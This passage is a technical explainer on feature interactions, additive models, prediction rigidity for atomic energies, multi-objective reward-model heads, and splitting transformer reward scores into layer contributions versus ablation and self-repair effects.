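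Anyone who already has Shapley values for many inputs can use a check that takes less computation. In f₂, the Shapley value of x₁ is always x₁, but that of x₂ is x₂x₃, so inputs with the same x₂ can get different values for it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a model is nearly additive within a region of inputs if every feature's Shapley values barely change with the other features there. The paper suggests predicting each feature's Shapley values from that feature alone and using the error to decide how far to trust a plot of them. This check covers a whole region, whereas a Shapley residual describes a single input.

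### Listing the interactions

Instead of a warning that something is missing, we can report the missing part. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a model as a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … 

The term for a set S of features is v(S) minus the terms for all its smaller subsets. For f₂ at (1, 1, 1), the term for x₁ is 1, the term for the pair x₂ and x₃ is 2, and all other terms are 0. The auction price becomes 1,100 + 900 − 900, where the last term is negative because the seller collects only one of the two bids.

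Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish versions of functional ANOVA that use a fixed baseline, interventional averages or conditional averages. They also show that the Shapley value divides each term equally among its features. In f₂, it splits the pair's 2 into 1 for x₂ and 1 for x₃.

When the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model. If each of the three features of f₂ has a variance of 1, x₁ contributes 1 and the product 4 to a total variance of 5. The best possible sum of single-feature curves therefore captures only 20% of the model's variance, even though the Shapley values are complete at every input.

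Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use this additive share as a benchmark in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn each explanation into a predictor by adding up its curves, then test how well it reproduces the model on new data. They prove that, with independent features, no additive explanation can score above the additive share, which they calculate from the model's average output at each value of a feature. This limit does not hold for dependent features, and on their real datasets 48% of the results from other explanation methods exceeded it. A low additive share is clear evidence of lost information only if the features are close to independent.

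### Stopping at pairs

A full decomposition needs a term for every set of features. Stopping at pairs leaves only 466 terms for 30 features, but then any effect of three or more features has to go somewhere. Interaction indices are rules for where to put it. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where the whole output of 1 requires all three features:

| Index, up to pairs | Each feature | Each pair | Sum |
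|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of a pair over the sets of other features. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, it isn't complete once it includes interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores completeness by keeping the functional ANOVA terms below the chosen order and moving everything above it into the highest-order terms, here the pairs. Faith-Shap adds a term for each pair to the regression behind KernelSHAP. It fits the values v(S) as closely as possible, but it gives −1/6 to features that do nothing on their own.

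Dividing a three-way effect among pairs therefore raises the same dispute as dividing a product between two features. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *InstaSHAP*. They show that Faith-Shap up to order k fully accounts for a model only if the model has no interactions among more than k features. Raising k moves the problem to larger groups and lengthens the explanation.

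Even a complete list of interaction values can be ambiguous about how features act together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two rules for two features that are each high half of the time. The first rule returns 1 if either feature is high, and is applied to a case where both are. The second returns 1 only if both are high, and is applied to a case where only the first is. The interaction value is −0.25 in both cases, although in the first case either high feature would be enough to produce the output of 1, while in the second the low feature prevents the high one from raising the output.

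### Computing interactions for large inputs

A 500-word answer has 124,750 pairs of words, so testing every combination isn't practical for language models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random parts of a text, records the model's score each time, and trains decision trees to predict the score from which parts are hidden. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. Trees suit the task because large interactions usually build on smaller ones. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one part from a strong interaction were also among the strongest interactions.

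About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set from the trees. Across four datasets, this method reproduced the models' outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than additive attributions did. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025).

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present a much faster way to extract interaction indices from trees. In tests on 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than earlier ones, often by orders of magnitude, and it can handle more than 1,000 features. It can also correct for the difference between the trees and the network, but the correction becomes noisier with more features and larger interactions. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, the user gets the trees' interactions, which may differ from the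 network's.

Exact methods involve a similar trade-off. *TT-FSI* (2026) computes Faith-Shap exactly with far less memory than before, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) needs a number of runs that grows only linearly with the number of features. However, its results are exact for a simpler model fitted to the original, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the simpler one fits it.

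Interactions can be worth estimating even if the final report leaves them out. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and gets more accurate estimates of the ordinary Shapley values.

### How much to report

To test whether single contributions are enough, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that can only add up separate effects of the features and comparing its accuracy with the network's. If the two accuracies are close, Shapley values can generally be trusted on that dataset. They often are close on tabular data, but the gap was large on a task of identifying birds in photographs.

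The evidence that additive explanations usually fail is weaker than it may look. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports that about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark contained interactions, but its detector also found interactions in some models that had none. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) conjectures that the smallest possible error of any single-feature attribution, totaled over all sets of features, grows exponentially with the number of features, even for simple polynomials. But the average error per set may well shrink, because the paper's fitted curve for one type of polynomial has the total error growing by about 22% with each added feature, while the number of sets doubles.

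Oh supplements the usual list with two numbers for each feature, its effect on its own and its removal difference. In f₂, these numbers distinguish x₁, which has 1 and 1, from x₂, which has 0 and 2. Oh compares the two numbers to label each feature as acting alone, or as amplified, made redundant, switched off or reversed by the others. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of contributions with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels. This count includes only confident labels, and the labels depend on how small an effect the user is willing to ignore.

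Measuring a feature's effect only when it is added first and when it is added last can also hide an interaction. One example is f = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − 2x₂x₃) at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Adding x₁ first or last doesn't change the output, so x₁ looks inactive, but adding it when exactly one of the other features is present raises the output by 1. Its Shapley value is 1/3 and its normalised residual is 0.58.

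A sensible compromise for most readers is to report the contributions, the two effects for each feature, and the few largest interactions, along with how well they reproduce the model's output when parts of the input are missing. In Oh's model of medical insurance costs, the most important pair is smoking and body-mass index. The other features added an average of 7,198 dollars to the effect of smoking alone among smokers with an index of 30 or more, but reduced it by an average of 8,804 dollars among smokers with a lower index. An insurance customer can understand this interaction without seeing the other 27 pairs of the model's eight inputs.

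## Networks whose output is a sum of parts

Some networks compute their output as a sum, so we can read the contributions directly. A neural additive model has a separate subnetwork for each feature and adds their outputs. Chemistry networks often predict the energy of a molecule by summing a predicted energy for each atom. Some reward models score an answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, then combine the scores.

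The parts add up exactly to the output, but the training data may not determine their values. Suppose every training example contains one A and one B, and every total is 10. A network that assigns 4 to A and 6 to B fits perfectly, and so does one that assigns 9 and 1. If we add an example with two As, no B and a total of 8, A has to be 4 and B has to be 6.

This works only if the network gives A the same value in both examples. If A's value can depend on whether it is next to another A or a B, the network could fit the new example and still split the 10 in any way.

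### Neural additive models

A neural additive model has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each fᵢ is a small network with one input. We can plot each fᵢ as a curve, called a shape function, and see what the model does with that feature. The interventional Shapley value of a feature is then just fᵢ(xᵢ) minus its average over the data, however strongly the features depend on one another.

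An ordinary network can also learn to be additive. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, gives a test that takes two inputs, x and x̃, and swaps the value of feature i between them:

Q = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

The model is additive exactly when Q is zero for every feature and every pair of inputs. In the auction, comparing bids of 1,100 and 900 with two bids of zero gives Q = 1,100 − 900 − 1,100 + 0 = −900, which is the interaction term from the previous section. Di Cecco adds the average of Q² to the training loss as a penalty. On California house prices, a mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470.

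Additivity doesn't make the curves unique, though. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe two kinds of freedom in choosing them. The simpler one is that constants can move between subnetworks. Adding 100 to the area subnetwork's output and subtracting 100 from the age subnetwork's leaves the sum unchanged, so the area subnetwork could return 340 for a house instead of 240. The usual remedy is to shift each curve so that its average over the data is zero. Comparing the house with a baseline also works, because the constant cancels in fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).

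Correlated inputs are a harder problem because an effect can move from one input to another with little change in the predictions. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, then x₁ + 3x₂, 4x₁ and 4x₂ all make the same predictions. More generally, some function of one feature may nearly equal a sum of functions of the others, which statisticians call concurvity. We can then add a multiple of that function to one feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of the matching functions from the other curves, and the predictions barely change. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states as a proposition that the separate effects are not identifiable under concurvity. Flexible networks make this worse because they can represent more such functions.

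Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on simulated data with seven features. The target depends directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise. An additive model given X₁, X₅ and X₆ had a test error of 0.528, and one given X₁, X₃ and X₆ had 0.539. Noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5, so the models are about equally good, but one attributes part of its output to X₅ and the other attributes that part to X₃.

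Some researchers penalize correlation between the curves. If two features are identical, this shifts all the credit to one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues also show that the curves can become less correlated and still depend on each other nonlinearly. They suggest showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

### Energies of atoms

Chemists who use machine learning have studied this problem in more detail. A molecule has a well-defined total energy, but physics does not determine how much of it belongs to each atom. Networks predict atomic energies anyway, because a model that sums them can learn from small structures and then run on much larger ones, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Researchers also use the atomic energies to calculate how heat flows through a material or to find unstable spots in it, for instance.

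*Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (Chong, Grasselli and colleagues, 2023) introduces local prediction rigidity (LPR), a measure of how firmly the training data determine each part. The idea is to force one part to change, let the rest of the model adjust as well as it can, and see how much worse the fit to the totals becomes.

Let Y_A be the true total for training example A, and let yᵢ(w) be the model's prediction for part i with weights w. Training minimises

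L(w) = ½ Σ_A [Y_A − Σᵢ yᵢ(w)]²

where the inner sum runs over the parts of A. The derivation has four steps:

1. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no linear term because w* is a minimum.
2. A small change in the weights changes part k by φₖᵀ(w − w*), where φₖ is the gradient of yₖ with respect to the weights. Require this change to equal ε.
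3. Of all the weight changes that meet this requirement, the one that raises the loss least is w − w* = ε H⁻¹φₖ / (φₖᵀH⁻¹φₖ).
4. Substituting this into the first step shows that the loss rises by ½ ε² / (φₖᵀH⁻¹φₖ).

The rigidity is the factor that multiplies ½ε²:

LPRₖ = 1 / (φₖᵀH⁻¹φₖ)

If it is large, even a small change in part k noticeably worsens the fit. If it is zero, the other parts can completely offset the change.

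For a linear model, φₖ is the list of features xₖ that describes the part, and H becomes C = XᵀX. Each row of X is the sum of the features of all the parts in one training example. This gives

LPRₖ = 1 / (xₖ C⁻¹ xₖᵀ)

We can apply this to the opening example by describing A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so that an example with one of each has the row (1, 1) and an example with two As has the row (2, 0):

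| Training examples | C | LPR of A | LPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A and one B | [1 1; 1 1] | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one with two As | [5 1; 1 1] | 4 | 0.8 |

In the first row, C has no inverse, but adding a small penalty μ on the squared weights makes it invertible. Both rigidities are then about 2μ, so they approach zero as μ does. In the second row, moving A from 4 to 5 raises the loss by ½ × 4 = 2, while moving B from 6 to 7 raises it by only 0.4, because a change in A can offset part of the effect.

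In a linear model, the totals determine a part's value if and only if we can build that part by adding and subtracting multiples of the training examples. For example, if one training example contains two As and another contains one A and one B, then A is half of the first example, and B is the second example minus that half.

The totals, 10 and 8, do not appear in the formula. For a linear model, rigidity depends only on which parts occur together in the training data, so we can compute it before knowing any energies. It can also reveal a problem that retraining would miss. With only the mixed example and a small penalty on the squared weights, every training run gives a split of 5 and 5, although the data do not determine the split.

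The formula also works for correlated features. In a linear model of n houses whose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation a, the contribution of the first feature at x₁ = 1 has a rigidity of about n(1 − a²). With a correlation of 0.9, the rigidity is 19% of its value for independent features.

### Tests of rigidity

Chong and colleagues first tried the idea on a polynomial in one variable, x, trained on four totals. When they forced one part away from its fitted value, the loss rose along a parabola, as expected from the derivation, and the parabola was much steeper for some parts than for others. They then built training data in which every total contained equal numbers of parts from two separate clusters of x values. Rigidity was low in both clusters, but adding one total with parts from only one cluster raised it in both, just as the example with two As fixes both A and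 B.

They found the same pattern in three materials, using models that predict an atom's energy from its similarity to atoms in the training data:

| Material | Original training data | Change to the data | Effect on rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | No structures with atoms that have too many or too few neighbours | Replace 10% with structures that contain such atoms | Rises by several orders of magnitude for these atoms |
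| Carbon | Graphite-like and diamond-like atoms, always 1:1 | Replace 10% with structures in another ratio, or replace one structure with a diamond crystal | Rises for both kinds of atom |
| Gallium arsenide | Gallium and arsenic, always 1:1 | Replace 10% with another ratio, pure gallium or pure arsenic | Rises for both elements |

A single diamond crystal is enough because all its atoms have the same surroundings, so each must contribute equally to the total energy. In silicon, the new data lowered the estimated uncertainty of some atomic energies by up to 112 millielectronvolts. The error in the total energy was only 3 to 6 millielectronvolts per atom, so a model can predict totals accurately while its parts remain very uncertain.

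Chong and colleagues chose settings that made the differences in these tests easy to see. They also ran a more realistic test on carbon films, with a training set of 1,000 structures and settings from an earlier study. Replacing ten structures with diamond-like crystals raised the rigidity of the most similar atoms by an average of 31%, and replacing ten with graphite-like crystals raised it by 54%. The error in the totals rose from 12% to at most 14%.

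Neural networks need further approximations, because training rarely reaches an exact minimum and H is difficult to compute. Chong and colleagues trained ten small networks on the carbon data. The networks' predictions agreed more closely for atoms with higher rigidity, as did those of the network and the similarity-based model. But rigidity no longer rose with an atom's similarity to diamond, which was common in the training data, so advice about which structures to add may not carry over fully to networks.

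For large networks, H has too many entries to be practical. Chong, Bigi and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry*, therefore use only the last layer, which is linear in many of these networks. If f is the list of numbers that enters the last layer for one atom, and each row of F holds the corresponding numbers for one training example, the rigidity is proportional to

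1 / [fᵀ(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹f]

where ς² is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This requires no retraining. They tested it on three kinds of network by training each one ten more times on different subsets of the data. In all three, atomic energies with higher rigidity varied less between runs.

The same formula can rate other parts of a sum, such as the short-range and long-range terms of an energy. It can also help choose new training data. In one test, a carbon model had been trained only on dense material without surfaces. Adding the structure that most increased the rigidity of the model's surface predictions reduced its error on surfaces by 0.297 electronvolts.

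High rigidity means that the data and the form of the model don't let a part's value vary much. It can't show that an atomic energy is correct, since there is no true value to compare it with. Low rigidity is more informative, because it indicates that an equally accurate model could have split the total differently.

### Reward models with labelled scores

A reward model can avoid this freedom if people rate the parts directly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, gives each answer five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built on the language model Llama-3 8B that combines 19 such scores into one. The part of the network that produces each score is called a head.

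Each head is a linear regression that predicts ratings of one quality from the model's final internal state. The ratings come from several datasets, some rated by humans and some by GPT-4. Each example has ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, and training ignores the missing ratings.

A second network, called the gate, reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This lets safety count for more when a prompt invites a harmful answer and for less when it asks for help with mathematics. Most heads also favour long answers, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one before combining them:

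R = Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity)

where rᵢ is the score from head i, gᵢ is its weight, and λᵢ is the value that makes the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. If we multiply this out, R is an exact weighted sum of the 19 original scores for any given prompt, and verbosity can have a negative weight.

Splitting the output into parts did not reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6.

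The labels can still mislead. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)* in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The heads predict human ratings of the answer fairly well. For helpfulness, the prediction is 2.8 and the true rating is 3. But the largest weight, 0.199, is on code complexity, followed by −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on following instructions.

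The ratings determine each head's scores only on the kinds of answers that judges rated. The code head, for example, was trained only on ratings of programming answers, so its training does not determine its score for a list of synonyms. The ratings do not determine the gate's weights, because the gate was trained only on which of two answers people preferred. That training rewards any weights that give a good total, so heads with similar scores can probably replace each other, just as correlated inputs can in an additive model.

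### An audit of the 19 heads

An informal audit of ArmoRM tested whether its individual heads predict human judgement. For each head, it counted how often the answer people preferred scored higher. A head passed if this happened in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was positive and statistically significant.

On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, only one of the 19 heads passed. It was labelled readability and agreed with people 71% of the time. On RewardBench, whose pairs mostly test one ability at a time, 17 heads passed. The audit also counted 18 as valid on HelpSteer2, in which people rate each answer on five qualities. The ratings made it possible to build pairs that differ by at least 2 points on one quality and by at most 1 point on each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 4:

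| Head | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, mainly this quality differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The audit concludes that the heads work but that hh-rlhf is a poor test of them, because people's choices there reflect many qualities. This is plausible, especially for verbosity. People judged some hh-rlhf pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the audit pooled them. When people prefer a refusal because it is harmless, a low helpfulness score may be correct.

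The contrast between 1 and 18 is weaker than it looks. Four of the heads in the table fall below 65% on overall quality in HelpSteer2, so they should not have passed. On hh-rlhf, three other heads agreed with people 57% to 61% of the time, which is above chance for 800 pairs but below the threshold. The five heads in the table were trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same five qualities, although the audit treats HelpSteer2 as independent of ArmoRM's training. The 86% figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs.

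The audit reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but Wang and colleagues list no heads with these names, so we can't be sure which heads some of the results describe. One affected finding is that four other heads, including "engagement" and "harmlessness", predicted helpfulness better than the helpfulness head did. The five heads in the table do match Wang and colleagues' list.

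The audit also found that the scores from many heads rise and fall together. On hh-rlhf answers, 25 pairs of heads had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the correlation between the helpfulness and correctness heads was 0.94. A developer therefore can't assume that a high helpfulness score reflects helpfulness rather than correctness.

### Recovering separate functions from an ordinary network

All these models have to be additive by design or by training. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, instead try to extract a function for each feature from an ordinary trained network, leaving the interactions in a remainder:

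f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) + remainder

NObSP stands for Nonlinear Oblique Subspace Projections. An oblique projection splits a vector into parts along overlapping directions without counting the overlap twice. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), then 2u + 3v = (5, 3). Ordinary projection, which drops a perpendicular onto each direction, gives 5u and 4v, because each result includes some of the other part. Projecting onto u along v, which means moving parallel to v until reaching the line through u, gives the correct 2u. Projecting onto v along u gives 3v.

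In a network, the vectors are lists of values over a set of calibration examples. For each feature k, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on every example with all features except k set to zero, and record the numbers that enter the last layer.
2. Do the same with only feature k set to zero.
3. Use regression to remove from the network's predictions everything that the numbers from step 2 can explain. Remove the same from the numbers in step 1.
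4. Fit what is left of the predictions with what is left of the numbers from step 1. This gives a list of coefficients βₖ.

The contribution gₖ(xₖ) is the product of βₖ and the numbers from step 1, after subtracting their averages. It depends only on xₖ, so we can plot it as a curve. For a network that computes x₁ + 3x₂, the contributions are x₁ and 3x₂ unless the two features are perfectly correlated.

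The method requires a linear last layer, which most regression networks have. It also assumes that zero is a sensible value for an absent feature, so the inputs should be scaled to have a mean of zero. Setting all features but one to zero can create unrealistic inputs, as can computing interventional Shapley values. The patterns that feature k can produce across the examples must not overlap completely with those of the other features. If they do, Caicedo and colleagues add a small penalty that selects the solution with the smallest coefficients. The answer is then unique, but for the same reason as the split of 5 and 5 in the example with A and B.

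They tested the method on data from a known formula:

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + e^x₃ + sin(2x₄) + 0·x₅ + noise

The curves recovered by NObSP explained 98.9% of the variation in the true ones, compared with 96.6% for KernelSHAP and 92.2% for integrated gradients. The useless feature x₅ also received the smallest contributions under NObSP. This is a favourable test because the true function is purely additive. The test also compares the curves with the formula instead of the network, so any mistakes the network made in learning the formula count against a method that reports them faithfully.

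The contributions from NObSP don't add up exactly to the output. In this test, their sum reproduced 97.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, and Caicedo and colleagues attribute the remaining 2.5% to interactions. Since the formula has no interactions, the network must have learned some by mistake or the method must have missed part of the separate effects. Caicedo and colleagues also say that the size of the remainder was hard to interpret in early experiments.

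Caicedo and colleagues compared examples from real datasets that differed mainly in one feature. NObSP matched the change in the output best on two datasets, while KernelSHAP did best on most of the others.

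## Contributions of layers and attention heads

The networks in the last section return a sum of parts because they were designed or trained to. An ordinary transformer also contains a sum, but its parts come from layers instead of features. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention sublayer gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result to this vector. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, adds its own result. Nothing else changes the vector, so its final value is the starting value plus all these additions.

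A reward model computes its score from the residual stream at the last token of the answer, which is

h_final = h_embed + Σ (attnₗ + mlpₗ)

where h_embed is the starting vector for that token and the sum runs over the layers l. Nadaf substitutes this into the formula from the first section, r = w·h_final + b, and gets

r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attnₗ + w·mlpₗ) + b

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, so its score splits into 66 terms, including the embedding and the constant b. An attention sublayer's output is a sum over its attention heads, so we can split the score further by head. Each head draws on its own selection of earlier tokens. To explain the difference between two answers' scores, we subtract their contributions term by term, and b cancels.

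### The final normalisation

This formula leaves out a step. Before applying w, most transformers divide the residual stream by its overall size N, which in Llama models is the square root of the average squared entry:

r = w·(h_final / N) + b

The norm also has learned weights, which we can include in w. But N depends on every component.

Suppose the residual stream is a vector with two entries, N is its length, w = (10, 0) and b = 0. Component A adds (3, 0) and component B adds (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the score is 10 × 3/5 = 6. If we treat the length as a constant 5, A contributes 6 and B contributes 0, which add up to the score. But without B, the length would be 3 and the score would be 10, so B lowers the score by 4 even though it adds nothing in the direction of w.

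The split is therefore exact for one answer if we hold N fixed, but it doesn't measure how the score would change if we removed a component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far these two quantities differ for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the norm, and compared the change in the output with the head's contribution at a fixed N. The two differed by 49% of the average change. They then replaced every norm in the network with division by a constant and fine-tuned the model to compensate, which reduced the difference to zero. This made the model slightly less accurate and more overconfident, and the contributions describe the modified model rather than the original.

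The norm N differs between answers, so a fixed w can't absorb it, although Nadaf treats it as absorbed. To split the gap between two answers exactly, we have to divide each answer's contributions by its own N.

### Direct contributions and ablation effects

Direct contributions can mislead even without a norm. Suppose the score is the second entry of a two-entry residual stream. Layer 1 writes 1 into the first entry, and layer 2 multiplies that entry by 5 and writes the result into the second. The score is 5, with direct contributions of 0 from layer 1 and 5 from layer 2. But if we remove layer 1, layer 2 multiplies 0 by 5 and the score falls to 0.

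The ablation effect of a component is the change in the output when we remove or replace the component and rerun the rest of the network. It is the removal difference from the second section, applied to components. Here removing either layer lowers the score by 5, so the two effects add up to 10, twice the score.

As with input features, we have to choose a replacement for the component's output. Researchers use zeros, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Activation patching uses the output from an input chosen for contrast. For a reward model, we can run the network on the worse answer, store one component's output, and insert it while running the network on the better answer. If layer 1 in the example writes 0.4 for the worse answer, patching in that value lowers the score from 5 to 2.

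Patching requires a separate run for every component. Nadaf reports that patching all 64 sublayers of a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about 30 minutes per pair of answers, while computing the direct contributions takes 10 seconds. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It multiplies the difference between a component's two stored outputs by the gradient of the score with respect to that output, like gradient times input with a baseline. It is known to be inaccurate for the residual stream between layers, and Baroni and colleagues found that removing the normalization layers did not make it more accurate.

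Integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues apply to hidden neurons, also include a component's influence through later layers. In the example, layers 1 and 2 each get 5. We can't add contributions from different layers, because the same 5 passes through both.

### When removing a contributor costs nothing

The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose layer 1 writes 5 directly into the score, and layer 2 adds whatever is missing from 5. Layer 1 contributes everything, but removing it changes nothing because layer 2 then supplies the 5. In a third network, layer 1 writes 10 and layer 2 cancels 70% of whatever layer 1 wrote. The table compares all three:

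| Network | Direct contributions of layers 1 and 2 | Change without layer 1 | Change without layer 2 | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: layer 2 multiplies layer 1's output | 0 and 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Backup: layer 2 fills in what is missing | 5 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Erasure: layer 2 cancels part of layer 1's output | 10 and −7 | −3 | +7 | −3 |

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When that layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost output. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before,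 as in the backup network. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less, as in the erasure network. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the output.

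Part of the repair came from the norm. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the norm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If N becomes N′, and no other component changes, the output changes by

(N/N′ − 1) × output + (N/N′) × change in the head's contribution

If the output is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio N/N′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the output by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they describe this figure as a rough guide.

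More recent studies differ on how much the norm contributes and examine the other mechanisms more closely. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations gradually from the value for a true statement to the value for a false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would respond suddenly. Of those 68, 52 pushed against the signal. This resembles the erasure network, where ablation releases an opposing force that was already present. The norm explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. They had selected units that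 promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so opposing units may be less common elsewhere.

Self-repair also means that ablating components one at a time can miss important ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses a well-known example from GPT-2 Small, the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

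Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score from the intact network. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main components are removed. The method requires one more run per head, and the user has to know the main heads already.

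### The reward-lens experiments

Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers per model from RewardBench. The pairs covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

The direct contributions were concentrated at the end of the network. The last MLP (mlp_L31, counting layers from 0) was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every category listed for either model. Nadaf also added up the contributions layer by layer to see when the gap between two answers appeared. In Skywork-Reward, the running total reached half of its final value only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it did so earlier, at 64% to 78% on average.

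ArmoRM's figures need some caution. Its gate depends on the prompt, so it has no fixed w, and Nadaf used the plain average of the heads' weights instead. The contributions therefore decompose an unweighted average of the 19 scores rather than the score the model returns.

For the comparison with patching, Nadaf inserted outputs from the worse answer into the run on the better one, one sublayer at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the direct contributions and the sizes of the patching effects across the 64 sublayers:

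| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Each of the six correlations comes from only the first pair of answers in its category. The hundreds of other pairs support the finding about late MLPs but not the mismatch with patching.

On the helpfulness pair for Skywork-Reward, the two methods picked out opposite ends of the network:

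| Rank | Largest direct contributions | Largest patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mlp_L31: 5.60 | mlp_L0: 30.31 |
| 2 | mlp_L30: 1.90 | mlp_L1: 11.53 |
| 3 | mlp_L29: 0.91 | attn_L0: 6.09 |

The late MLPs with the largest contributions had patching effects near zero. On the software's web page, Nadaf advises users to explore with direct contributions and confirm important claims by patching.

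### Redundancy or relay

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late MLP but nothing later can replace an early layer.

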